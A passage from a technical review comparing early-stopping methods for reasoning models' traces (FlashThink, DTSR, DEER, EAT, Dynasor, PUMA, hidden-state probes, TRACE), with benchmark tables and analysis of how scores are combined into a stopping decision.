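The second question is whether the trace already contains enough to answer the problem. *FlashThink* (Jiang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) used a separate 7-billion-parameter model that read the trace after each chunk and answered yes or no. On four sets of mathematics, science and reading problems, the method shortened the traces of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by about 77% without lowering average accuracy.

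That saving is far larger than the one Kim and colleagues found, and it probably overstates the benefit. Jiang and colleagues count only the tokens in the trace, but a model that has to stop its trace early may continue reasoning in its final answer. When Tan and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model skip its trace on MATH-500, it wrote 3,550 tokens per problem, slightly more than the 3,462 it wrote with a trace. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, also found signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of the early exits they forced on Qwen3.5-4B.

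In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) have the reasoning model judge its own trace, using a method they call Dynamic Thought Sufficiency in Reasoning (DTSR). The system detects phrases such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "But let me", which often appear just after the point where the model could first have answered correctly. If the model has written at least 64 tokens since the last check, the system copies the problem and the trace into a fresh conversation and prompts the model for a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means that the model can reach the final answer without further reasoning. A score of 100 ends the trace, and after any lower score the model resumes where it paused.

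In one example, a programming problem about a grid of numbers, Qwen3-14B scored its reasoning 50, then 90, then 100. It finished in 824 tokens, compared with 10,596 when nothing interrupted it. Xiang and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, and typical savings are smaller. Across four sets of mathematics problems and GPQA, DTSR produced these averages:

| Model | Accuracy, uninterrupted | Accuracy with DTSR | Tokens saved |
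|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 81.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 84.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 84.6% | 28.9% |

DTSR was 1.5 to 1.8 points more accurate than DEER on all three models and used fewer tokens. On programming problems it more than halved the output of the two smaller models, with a small loss of accuracy.

### What does the change of question gain?

The two questions overlap, so the new question may not explain these results. Kim and colleagues already instruct the model to consider whether it has "sufficiently explored the problem", and DTSR prompts the model for its "confidence" that the reasoning is sufficient. Both teams tested Qwen3-32B on three of the same problem sets, which allows a rough comparison.

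| Problem set | Tokens saved, confidence label | Tokens saved, DTSR | Accuracy change, confidence label | Accuracy change, DTSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 32.5% | 40.7% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 22.7% | 32.2% | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 29.6% | 17.8% | +0.2 | +1.0 |

DTSR saved more on mathematics and less on science. The experiments had different set-ups, and the uninterrupted model wrote more in Xiang and colleagues' tests, so these figures don't show which question is better.

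Where the system asks the question also seems to matter. Xiang and colleagues tested a variant, DTSR-1, that puts the same question inside the trace instead of in a fresh conversation. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.2% and average length rose from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens. Lowering the threshold to 95 reduced the length to 2,457 tokens, but accuracy fell further, to 93.8%. The accuracy differences are only four to six problems out of 500, so the extra length is stronger evidence that placement matters.

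Xiang and colleagues conclude that a model judges reasoning better as an outside observer than as a participant. The format of the prompts could also explain the result. The fresh conversation has the familiar form of a user's question followed by a reply, whereas DTSR-1 inserts an instruction into the middle of the model's own text, a format the model would rarely have seen in training.

One advantage of the sufficiency question is that it can apply to work with no short answer, such as a program or an essay, where a trial answer would be long and hard to score. Xiang and colleagues show DTSR working on an open question about how life would adapt if gravity halved, but this is a single example and they don't measure the quality of the result.

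But a step can be sufficient to give an answer without being correct. In the earlier problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5, the first step gives an answer of 53 but counts the overlap twice. If the model hasn't detected that error, it has no basis for scoring the step below 100, and changing the question won't reveal the error.

The sufficiency question at least failed more safely in Tan and colleagues' experiment. When they asked models FlashThink's version of it before any reasoning, the models always chose to continue, so accuracy never fell. That is a sensible default, but it doesn't separate problems that need reasoning from those that don't. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model could have answered 88% of one set of school mathematics problems correctly without any reasoning trace.

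Nguyen and colleagues tested stopping methods independently and got much less favourable results. They compared ten methods on five open models and counted the tokens each method used for checks. With a threshold of 80, DTSR-1 lowered average accuracy on five sets of mathematics and science problems by 12 to 28 points for four of the models and by 2 points for the fifth. Qwen3.5-9B's average fell from 82.1% to 53.9%, barely above the 51.3% it scored with no reasoning at all. DEER lowered accuracy by 3 to 12 points on the same traces.

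This test suggests that DTSR is fragile, since two modest changes to the set-up ruined it. But it isn't a fair test of DTSR as designed, because Xiang and colleagues had already found that the in-trace version was worse and that accuracy dropped significantly at lower thresholds.

Even when DTSR-1 led to a right answer, the shortened trace often supported it less well. Nguyen and colleagues had a separate model score how well each trace justified its answer, from 10 to 100. Traces with correct answers scored 2 to 32 points lower under DTSR-1 than under full reasoning in all 16 combinations of model and problem set. Among traces that scored below 50, the main fault was an incomplete derivation, which a question about sufficiency ought to catch, in 52% of those under DTSR-1 and 36% of those under full reasoning.

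### The cost of asking repeatedly

Each query adds computation, so a stopping rule is useful only if it saves more than it adds. QwQ-32B answered an average of 55 confidence queries per trace on AIME24. Kim and colleagues define length as the number of generated tokens but don't specify whether that includes the queries. If it doesn't, and each query adds around ten tokens, the queries would offset about 550 of the roughly 2,200 tokens that the method saved on those problems, or a quarter of the saving.

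One remedy is to ask less often. When Kim and colleagues asked the model every 1,000 tokens instead of at each "Wait", queries fell to 12. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 77.8%, but the saving shrank from 16% to 10% because the model often ran past a point where it could have stopped. Asking every 100 tokens required 91 queries and saved 20%, but accuracy fell to 74.4%.

Checking adds far more tokens in some designs than in others. In *SABER* (2026), which tests short continuations of the trace, the checks made up 3.8% of the reasoning on average. The repeated trial answers in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) added 45% to 85% of the original trace's tokens. A method with that overhead would have to stop very early just to save as many tokens as it adds.

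Researchers have often left the tokens generated by these checks out of their reported totals. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, point out that this is true of the papers that introduced DEER and Dynasor, a method that looks for repeated trial answers. When Mo and colleagues included these tokens, DEER still saved 28% of the tokens on mathematics problems and lost about half a point of accuracy. Including them therefore needn't overturn a result, but readers need the full count to know whether it does.

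DTSR also requires computation that isn't included in a count of generated tokens. A model normally stores its intermediate calculations for text it has already processed, and it can reuse them when the question is inserted into the trace. When the question is put in a fresh conversation, the model has to read the whole trace again. Ten checks at intervals of 400 tokens would mean reading 22,000 tokens to monitor a trace of 4,000. Reading is much faster than writing, though, and a system could reduce the rereading by also storing the calculations from earlier checks. Nguyen and colleagues chose DTSR-1 to avoid this problem, so they tested the version that needs less computation but is less accurate.

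Running time includes both reading and writing, so it better shows whether the checks save more time than they add. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, DTSR reduced the average time per problem from 3.1 to 1.9 seconds on MATH-500 and from 8.3 to 6.2 seconds on AMC 2023. DEER also wrote fewer tokens than the uninterrupted model but took longer, averaging 4.2 seconds on MATH-500 and 15.6 on AMC 2023. Part of that delay came from the software, which made each problem in a batch wait until all were ready for a check.

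## Can the same judgement be read from the model without asking it?

A system can also judge the reasoning without asking the model to assess it, although most such methods still interrupt the trace to get a trial answer.

### Confidence in a trial answer

DEER, the comparison method in the previous section, relies on token probabilities. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model could stop early and still answer correctly. They cut a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's traces on AIME problems at various points and forced the model to answer at each one. About 75% of the traces had a point where the forced answer was right, and in 37% that point came in the first half.

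To find such a point, DEER waits until the model writes "Wait" or a similar word, then replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer. It averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

confidence = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

If the result is above a threshold, usually 0.95, the system closes the trace and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise the system discards the trial answer and the model resumes where it left off.

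An ordinary average can hide one low-probability token in a long answer. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the tenth has 0.55, the average is 0.954, which passes the threshold. Min and colleagues, following a later version of DEER, use the geometric mean, which in this example is 0.941 and fails.

On four distilled DeepSeek models, DEER shortened traces by 31% to 43% and raised average accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points. Some of that gain came from small problem sets, such as AMC 2023, where the 7-billion-parameter model's 12.5-point improvement amounts to five problems out of 40. Yang and colleagues extended the tests to 11 models and 10 benchmarks in the version published in 2026, and the average reduction in trace length ranged from 19% to 80%.

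Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER adds a second condition for them, that the model ends its reasoning unprompted after giving a trial answer. On MATH-500, Xiang and colleagues found that this condition alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone.

Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *CALM* that DEER almost never stopped early on GPQA, so the trial answers made the output of three models 1% to 2% longer. Min and colleagues point out that a one-letter answer shares probability with every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose A has a probability of 0.45, the other three letters share 0.05, and unrelated tokens take the remaining 0.50. The confidence in A is only 0.45, although A is nine times as likely as the other three letters combined. Counting only the four letters raises the confidence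 to 0.90.

### Entropy

*Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is zero if the model is certain of the token, and 1 bit if it is evenly split between two. Tan and colleagues describe one approach that computes the entropy of a whole trial answer and stops the reasoning once that entropy is low enough.

*EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single token can be enough to judge when to stop. After each paragraph of the trace, the system temporarily adds the marker that ends the reasoning and computes the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token. Older models also need a fixed lead-in after the marker. The entropy usually starts high, falls as the model works, and levels off at about the point where further reasoning stops improving accuracy.

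The stopping rule therefore looks for a steady entropy rather than a low one. It keeps a running mean and a running variance, updated after every paragraph:

mean ← 0.8 × mean + 0.2 × new entropy

variance ← 0.8 × variance + 0.2 × (new entropy − mean)²

After the first 20 paragraphs, the system stops as soon as the variance of the entropy falls below a threshold. On MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME, this used 13% to 21% fewer tokens without lowering accuracy. The variance also falls when the model stays undecided between two answers, so a steady entropy doesn't mean that the model is confident, or that its answer is right. Stopping may still be sensible in that case, since more reasoning no longer helps.

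### Agreement between trial answers

Dynasor, developed by the research group Hao AI Lab, works without probabilities. It interrupts the model every 32, 64 or 128 tokens with a sentence beginning "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and lets the model fill in the answer. It stops the model after a set number of identical answers in a row, ignoring any answer that the model follows with a word such as "wait" or "hmm". The group reports that the method uses up to 29% fewer tokens on three sets of mathematics problems at comparable accuracy. On the full-sized DeepSeek-R1, the reduction was 12% on AIME problems and 24% on AMC problems.

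When trial answers all come from the same line of reasoning, agreement among them shows only that the line hasn't changed. Agreement is good evidence when the answers come from independent attempts. Mo and colleagues describe a MATH-500 problem on which a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row. A rule requiring three matching answers would have stopped the model after 256 tokens. When allowed to continue, it reached the correct answer, 46.

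Many early answers seem to be placeholders that the model gives only because it is prompted for an answer. Mo and colleagues used two different wordings to request an answer at the same points in the same traces. The two answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace, compared with 16% in the final third. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which the model had repeatedly given a wrong answer. The model had not yet converged on any answer in 57% of them, and it had settled on the wrong one in only 25%. The prompt's format caused the rest.

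Requiring a longer run of matching answers makes the rule more reliable but removes most of the savings. With 12 matching answers, the rule saved 32% of the tokens, but 10.6% of its stops returned an answer that the model later abandoned. Of those 216 stops, 155 returned a wrong answer that the full trace went on to correct, and only 16 kept a right answer that the full trace replaced with a wrong one. With 30 matching answers, 7.2% of stops still returned an answer that the model later abandoned, and the saving fell to 8%.

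Mo and colleagues tried 3,520 versions of the agreement rule, and none met any of the three standards for accuracy and savings that they had set in advance. DEER met all three. At a 28% saving, DEER lost half a point of accuracy, while the best agreement rule lost 6.0 points.

Agreement may still be useful if it triggers something milder than ending the trace. Liu, Li and colleagues propose CALM, which waits for four matching answers and then prevents the model from writing "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm", but lets it finish its reasoning. The strict version cut tokens by 19% to 25% on four models, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Answering at the first agreement would instead have lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on olympiad problems from 56.4% to 46.0%.

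### How much harm do wrong exits do?

Min and colleagues found that 44% of first exits based on confidence and 64% of those based on agreement failed. These rates overstate the harm of stopping early, because full reasoning would also have missed many of those problems. They also don't account for exits that keep a right answer the model would later have abandoned.

The test was also harsher than DEER itself, because Min and colleagues applied the confidence rule at every step, whereas DEER checks only at words such as "Wait". The extra checks give a briefly overconfident model more chances to trigger the rule. When they ran DEER itself, average accuracy across the five models fell by only about 0.6 points. The bigger problem was that it saved only about 7% of tokens on average, because on one model the trial answers and longer traces raised the total by 31%. Other tests have found larger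 accuracy losses, including the independent comparison described earlier, in which DEER lost 3 to 12 points.

Premature exits may do more harm to stronger models, which are more likely to correct themselves. If allowed to continue, Qwen3-30B, the most accurate of the five, would have corrected 57% of its wrong confidence-based exits, compared with 29% to 45% for the others. Changing the thresholds did not solve the problem in a smaller test on one model. *Risk-Controlled Early Exit for Reasoning-Model Services* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) shows that an operator can still use sample problems to limit the share of correct answers lost.

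### Repetition between steps

Min and colleagues designed PUMA around the idea that a trial answer can look ready while the model is still making progress. PUMA first checks whether the reasoning has become repetitive and only then checks the answer.

A small language model, separate from the one doing the reasoning, converts each step into a vector (a list of numbers that represents the step's content). The redundancy score is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the current step and the previous one. A step counts as redundant if its score is above 0.35.

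Two steps about the same equation can both advance the solution, so similarity of meaning alone doesn't show that a step is redundant. Min and colleagues therefore trained the detector on about 700,000 examples, which language models produced by labeling real steps and writing artificial redundant ones. Without this training, accuracy fell by about 3 points on the two models they tested.

A flag doesn't end the trace. The system requests a trial answer at the flagged step, lets the model continue to the next flagged step, and requests another. It stops only if all three of these conditions hold:

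1. The confidence in the first answer, C₁, is above 0.98.
2. The second answer is the same as the first.
3. The confidence in the second answer, C₂, is at least C₁ − 0.03.

Suppose the first flagged step gives 47 with a confidence of 0.99. If the next one also gives 47, with a confidence of 0.97, the system stops, because 0.97 is above the required 0.96. If the confidence is 0.94 instead, or the answer is different, the model continues.

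The system also has a fallback for traces that keep repeating themselves without meeting these conditions. After 50 steps, it can stop after a set number of consecutive redundant steps, provided that the best trial answer so far had a confidence above 0.8. The required number of redundant steps differs between models, and one model doesn't use the fallback. Most of these exits occur on problems that full reasoning would also get wrong, so they save tokens with little loss of accuracy.

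Checking for redundancy first helps keep PUMA from stopping too soon when the model is confident early. In the problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5, the first step gives 53, perhaps with high confidence, and the second introduces the overlap. Because the overlap is new, a working detector would not flag the second step as redundant, so PUMA would not check the answer yet. The redundancy check also reduces the number of trial answers. When Min and colleagues removed it from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the model needed 3.3 times as many, and its accuracy fell from 60.2% to 56.1%.

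Redundancy alone is also not enough to decide when to stop, because a model can repeat a wrong idea or keep repeating itself without reaching an answer. When the researchers kept the redundancy check but removed the confidence and agreement checks, accuracy fell to 44.0%.

### PUMA's results

PUMA reduced token use by an average of 26.2% while preserving accuracy, across five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and five sets of mathematics and science problems. The token count includes the trial answers.

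| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, PUMA | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.0% | 60.2% | 35.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63.7% | 64.6% | 24.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.2% | 69.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-8B | 64.3% | 64.7% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 81.7% | 82.5% | 28.2% |

The average accuracy gain of about 0.8 points comes from giving each problem set equal weight, so 30 AIME problems count as much as 675 olympiad problems. If every problem is weighted equally, as Min and colleagues do for tokens, the gain becomes a loss of about 0.4 points. It is still fair to describe accuracy as "preserved", but there is no good evidence that it improved.

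Liu, Li and colleagues ran PUMA on four models, three of which Min and colleagues had also used, and got somewhat weaker results. PUMA saved 15% to 24% of the tokens and lost 0.4 to 1.6 points of accuracy. DEER lost a similar amount of accuracy in the same tests but saved only 5% to 19% of the tokens.

PUMA also saves time, which DEER often doesn't. In Min and colleagues' tests, it ran 1.40 times as fast as full reasoning on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 1.28 times as fast on the 14-billion-parameter one. DEER was slower than full reasoning on both.

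### Probes on hidden states

A probe uses the model's *hidden states*, the numbers it computes internally for each token. It can judge whether the current answer is right and also score individual reasoning steps. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a step-scoring probe called ReProbe, which has fewer than 10 million parameters. It learns from steps that a language model has labeled correct or incorrect, so it may also learn that model's labeling mistakes.

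Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options a model would eventually choose. They used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion), both far larger than the models in most early-exit experiments. A simple probe that looked at one token at a time did little better than chance. The probe that worked, an *attention probe*, learns which tokens in the trace so far are most informative and combines their hidden states.

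Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the final choice: interrupting the model to force an answer, and having a separate model read the trace and report whether it had indicated an answer yet. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice well before the separate model could. They call this *performative* reasoning, in which the model keeps writing as if it were working out an answer that can already be read from its hidden states. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became readable from its hidden states and its text at about the same rate.

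In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the historical term "New World Order". The probe was more than 90% confident in option B before the reasoning began, and its confidence barely changed while the model went through all four options three times. The probe stayed above 90% throughout in 215 of 522 MMLU traces. But the model's words of reconsideration were not just for show, since steps in which it backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization were about twice as common in the other traces, where the probe was less confident.

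Stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's performance on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of performance and saved 50% of the tokens. At that rate, a model that normally scores 90% would drop to about 87%, a larger loss than PUMA's. The probe also supplies the answer itself, which is possible only because there are four fixed options, so the result doesn't show that the method would work on open-ended mathematics problems.

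A probe can also give high confidence too early. On a question about Python 3, it gave 90% confidence to an answer that fitted the older Python 2. At step 38 the model's reasoning identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to the right answer. A system with a threshold just below 90% would have stopped before the correction. The probe predicts the model's answer, so if the model had never corrected its mistake, the probe could have kept giving high confidence to the wrong option.

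### Which signals need access, and which transfer?

| Signal | What the system needs | How well it transfers to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Trial-answer confidence (DEER) | Ability to interrupt the trace; token probabilities | No training, but Qwen3 needed an extra condition |
| Agreement (Dynasor) | Ability to interrupt the trace | No training, but no tested rule was both safe and economical |
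| Entropy of one token (EAT) | Probabilities for that token, from the model or a substitute | A small model can compute it from another model's trace |
| Attention probe | Hidden states and training examples | Needs a new probe for each model |
| Repetition plus answer checks (PUMA) | Text for the first stage; interruption and token probabilities for the second | Same detector and main thresholds on all five models; fallback set separately |

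Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on MMLU and used them on GPQA without further training, but each probe works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on. PUMA's detector takes text as input, so it isn't tied to one model. Min and colleagues trained it on traces from models outside their main test, and also applied it unchanged to two models that reason about images. It saved roughly a quarter to a third of the tokens, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points. For programming problems, they had to raise the redundancy threshold from 0.35 to 0.50.

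Wang and colleagues suggest that their substitute model could have as few as 1.5 billion parameters and could monitor a commercial model that doesn't expose its token probabilities. But the substitute still has to read the reasoning as the monitored model writes it, so the method wouldn't work through an interface like OpenAI's, which hides the reasoning.

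## How are several scores combined into one decision?

A governing module often has more than one score. A critic may have rated every step, a model may have rated its own answer in several ways, or the system may have measured confidence at many points along the trace. How the stopping rule combines these scores into one decision can change what that decision is.

Suppose a critic rates the 20 steps of a trace and gives 19 of them 0.98 and the other one 0.3.

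| Rule | Result for this trace | What the rule assumes about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.946 | Good steps can make up for a bad one |
| Minimum | 0.3 | One error spoils the whole trace |
| Product | About 0.20 | Every step must be right, and each new step adds risk |
| All conditions must hold (here, every step above 0.5) | Fails | Each check catches errors that the others miss |
| Veto by a critical flag | Rejected only if the critic flags the weak step | Nothing can make up for certain errors, and the critic recognizes them |
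| Learned classifier | Depends on its training examples | New errors will follow the same pattern as old ones |

If the governing module accepts any score above 0.9, this trace passes under the mean but fails under the minimum and the product. The right rule depends on whether later steps use the weak one. Rejecting the trace wastes good work if the weak step is a side remark that the model never uses, but if every later step builds on it, their high scores are weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

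The product also depends heavily on length. Twenty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.67, and a hundred have a product of 0.13, lower than for the short trace with an obvious weak point. These would be the correct probabilities of an error-free trace if each step really had a 2% chance of introducing an error, but critics' scores are seldom that well calibrated.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares four rules for choosing the best of up to 128 finished solutions to mathematics problems. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, and the maximum did poorly, since one excellent step doesn't rule out errors elsewhere. The paper still adopts the minimum, on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof. In *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), averaging the log-odds of the step scores also beat the minimum. On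 the 20-step trace, that average is 0.975, which is even more lenient than the plain mean. Averaging probably does well because critics make mistakes. The minimum relies on a single rating, and a longer trace is more likely to contain a good step that the critic has wrongly rated low.

Both tests used finished solutions. In an unfinished trace, the minimum and the product can't rise as steps are added, so a rule that stops when the minimum is above 0.9 will stop after the first step or not at all. In the counting problem, a critic that gave 0.3 to the step that reached 53 would keep the minimum from rising above 0.3 even after the model had corrected its answer to 47. A low minimum makes more sense as a signal to start again. The simplest alternative is to use only the latest step's score, which *VersaPRM* (2025) lists as a standard option alongside the minimum and the average. This lets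 a trace recover from an early mistake, but a single score that is too high can end it too early.

Despite these difficulties, rating steps separately seems worthwhile. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (2025) found that it generally improved error detection in dialogues and in tasks where a model uses tools.

### Requiring several checks to pass

PUMA, described in the previous section, requires several checks to pass because Min and colleagues found that confidence and agreement each caused many wrong exits when used alone.

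How much a second check helps depends on whether the two checks fail on the same cases. Suppose each one passes 20% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to pass lets through 4% of wrong answers and 64% of right ones, so the system stops on far fewer wrong answers but misses some chances to stop on right ones. If the two checks always make the same mistakes, the second one changes nothing. Coherence and utility ratings that rise and fall together, like those discussed earlier, come close to that case. A rule that accepts an answer when either check passes it, like the one suggested for the Metacognitive State Vector, would let through 36% of wrong answers if the checks were independent.

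A vote is a compromise between requiring all stopping methods to agree and letting any one of them end the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues tested a rule that stops when a set share of the methods recommend it. On mathematics and science problems, its accuracy was 4 to 15 points below full reasoning on all five models. On the study's own measure of efficiency, which balances accuracy against token use, the vote scored best on two of the five models, but it did not consistently beat the best individual methods in it. One likely reason is that many of the methods use the same trial answer, so a confident mistake can make several of them wrong at once.

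### Veto by a critical flag

A veto lets one severe fault override every other score. *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) used one to grade arguments about student essays. One model argued for an essay's strengths and another for its weaknesses. A separate judge scored each argument from 1 to 3 for following instructions, for justifying its claims and for citing evidence. The judge also flagged severe failures, such as invented evidence or a major contradiction.

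quality = 0 if the judge raises the flag; otherwise, the sum of the three scores

For example, a fluent argument that quotes a passage the essay doesn't contain might score 3, 3 and 1. The veto reduces its total from 7 to 0, so it no longer beats an honest but mediocre argument that scores 2 on each and totals 6.

A veto is sensitive to false alarms. If a critic wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, and these mistakes were independent, the veto would reject 64% of sound 20-step traces. Flags on individual steps would therefore need to be much more reliable than a flag on a whole answer.

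Raising the flag from the arguing model's token probabilities would take less computation than using a judge, but this worked well for only one of the two roles. For arguments in an essay's favour, the best probability-based measure predicted the judge's flag with an AUROC of 0.85 on one set of essays and 0.76 on the other. For critical arguments, the best AUROC was only about 0.63 on both sets. These figures are probably optimistic, because each comes from the best of many candidate measures. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.804 and 0.634, which match the averages of the earlier results and so don't look like independent confirmation. Neither paper tests whether the veto leads to better decisions.

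### Several ratings of one answer

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on combining different self-assessments. In the study, 12 models answered questions from 38 tasks in areas such as coding, mathematics, science and social reasoning. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance from 1 to 10. All of these except confidence come from cognitive appraisal theory, a psychological account of how people evaluate their situations. The prompt didn't define the terms, so each model's ratings depended on how it interpreted them.

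Bhattacharyya and colleagues then tested how well the ratings predicted failure, treating high effort as a sign of failure. The table shows the change in AUROC compared with using confidence alone.

| Models and tasks | Plain average of all seven | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 commercial models, standard tasks | −0.121 | +0.033 | +0.053 |
| 3 commercial models, hard tasks | −0.110 | +0.082 | +0.107 |
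| 9 open models, standard tasks | −0.068 | +0.092 | +0.107 |
| 9 open models, hard tasks | −0.100 | +0.147 | +0.169 |

Random forests and gradient boosting are standard methods that learn from labeled examples how to combine several inputs. Both improved the average prediction in every group, while plain averaging made it worse in every group. Averaging gives every rating the same weight, including pleasantness, self-esteem and goal relevance, which predicted almost nothing on their own. Suppose a right answer scores 8 on each of the four useful ratings and 5 on these three, while a wrong answer scores 7 on the useful ratings and 8 on these three. The wrong answer then has the higher average, 7.4 against 6.7, even though it scores lower on every useful rating.

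A governing module that averages its dimension scores by default may therefore do worse than one that uses confidence alone. But learning weights requires problems with known answers, and it may not help. The random forest's gain on standard tasks varied so much between the three commercial models that the forest must have made predictions worse for at least one.

Choosing a better single rating also helped. The best rating for each model, usually effort or ability, had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence on average. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but effort and ability came out best too often for luck alone to explain. Effort was also the least overoptimistic rating. It worked best on reasoning tasks, whereas ability and confidence worked better on tasks that mainly require recall.

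It's less clear what a model's effort ratings measure. They correlate only weakly with response length and still predict failure after controlling for it, so they reflect more than the number of tokens. Larger models also give lower effort ratings on the same tasks. Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings reflect real self-monitoring or learned associations with types of question.

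A model can also combine the scores itself. In one experiment, each model reflected on its confidence, effort, ability or a combination of these before answering a hard question, and could then decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. On the questions it chose to answer, it got 35.2% right after reflecting on confidence, 39.4% after effort, and 41.5% after all three. Gemini 3 Flash rose only from 52.4% to 53.2% with all three, because it rarely declined. Its ratings were still informative, so an external rule might have made better use of them.

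All this evidence is indirect for deciding when to stop within a trace. The models rated finished answers, and because the results pool 38 tasks, a rating scores better if it separates easy tasks from hard ones.

### Training a classifier to stop

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, tested a learned combination on unfinished traces. Their system requests trial answers at up to 14 points. At each one, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) combines eight features:

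- the number of tokens used so far, and the number of the checkpoint
- the average log-probability and entropy of the trial answer's tokens
- whether the answer matches the previous one, how long the current run of matching answers is, and what share of all trial answers agree with it
- how often words such as "wait" appear in the trace

The classifier predicts whether stopping is safe, meaning that the trial answer is right or that full reasoning would also fail. Stopping early on a problem the model can't solve saves tokens without losing accuracy. With two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, a classifier trained to predict only whether the trial answer was right cut token use by 4 to 10 percentage points less.

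Dong and colleagues allowed each rule to change the answer from right to wrong on at most 5% of all questions. On those mathematics problems, the full classifier saved an average of 38% of the tokens, and accuracy fell by 2.4 to 2.9 points. The best single group of features saved 22%, less than the 25% saved by cutting off every trace at the same length. A single signal sometimes gives a wrong answer a high confidence score, so it needs a very strict threshold to stay within the 5% limit, and it then rarely stops a trace early.

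Learned weights didn't always help. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, the classifier saved 4 to 14 points less than the fixed cut-off. Removing its confidence features improved the savings on all four models tested, so a signal that doesn't suit the task can make even a trained combination perform worse.

The amount of labeled data needed also varied. For Qwen3-32B on school mathematics, training on 50 questions beat the fixed cut-off by 15.0 points, close to the 17.0-point lead from training on 500. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, training on 50 questions gave a lead of only 4.3 points, compared with 11.5 points from 500.

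### Combining scores over time

A system can also combine readings of the same signal at successive steps. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) first reports a test of a rule that stops when confidence at a single step is high enough. On four sets of hard mathematics problems, a distilled DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.44 under this rule and 0.55 with full reasoning. That loss is unusually large. DEER, which also acts on a single confidence reading, averaged 0.51 with the same model and problems.

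Their own method, TRACE, looks at the five most recent steps. The system requests a trial answer at each step and measures confidence from the entropy of its tokens. It then gives each answer in the window a stability score:

stability = 0.7 × share of the five steps that gave this answer + 0.3 × average confidence in those steps

The system stops when the highest stability score exceeds 0.8. In the counting problem, suppose the last five trial answers are 53, 47, 47, 47 and 47, and the average confidence in 47 is 0.9. Because four of the five answers are 47, its score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83, and the system stops. One step earlier, only three of the five answers would have been 47, and even perfect confidence would have given it a score of only 0.72. The answer 53 would have scored at most 0.44 when it first appeared.

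With these weights, TRACE exits early only when four of the five answers match and their average confidence is above 0.8, or when all five match and the average is above about a third. Confidence therefore matters little once all five answers agree. A model that repeats a wrong answer for several steps, like the one that gave 37 ten times in a row, would probably still trigger an early exit.

TRACE did well in Li and colleagues' tests on five sets of mathematics problems. The token savings are relative to full reasoning.

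| Model | Accuracy, full reasoning | Accuracy, TRACE | Tokens saved, TRACE | Accuracy, DEER | Tokens saved, DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5% | 79.3% | 29.9% | 76.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.9% | 75.7% | 25.9% | 73.4% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 80.7% | 22.0% | 75.6% | 19.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.7% | 61.2% | 21.2% | 57.9% | 15.9% |

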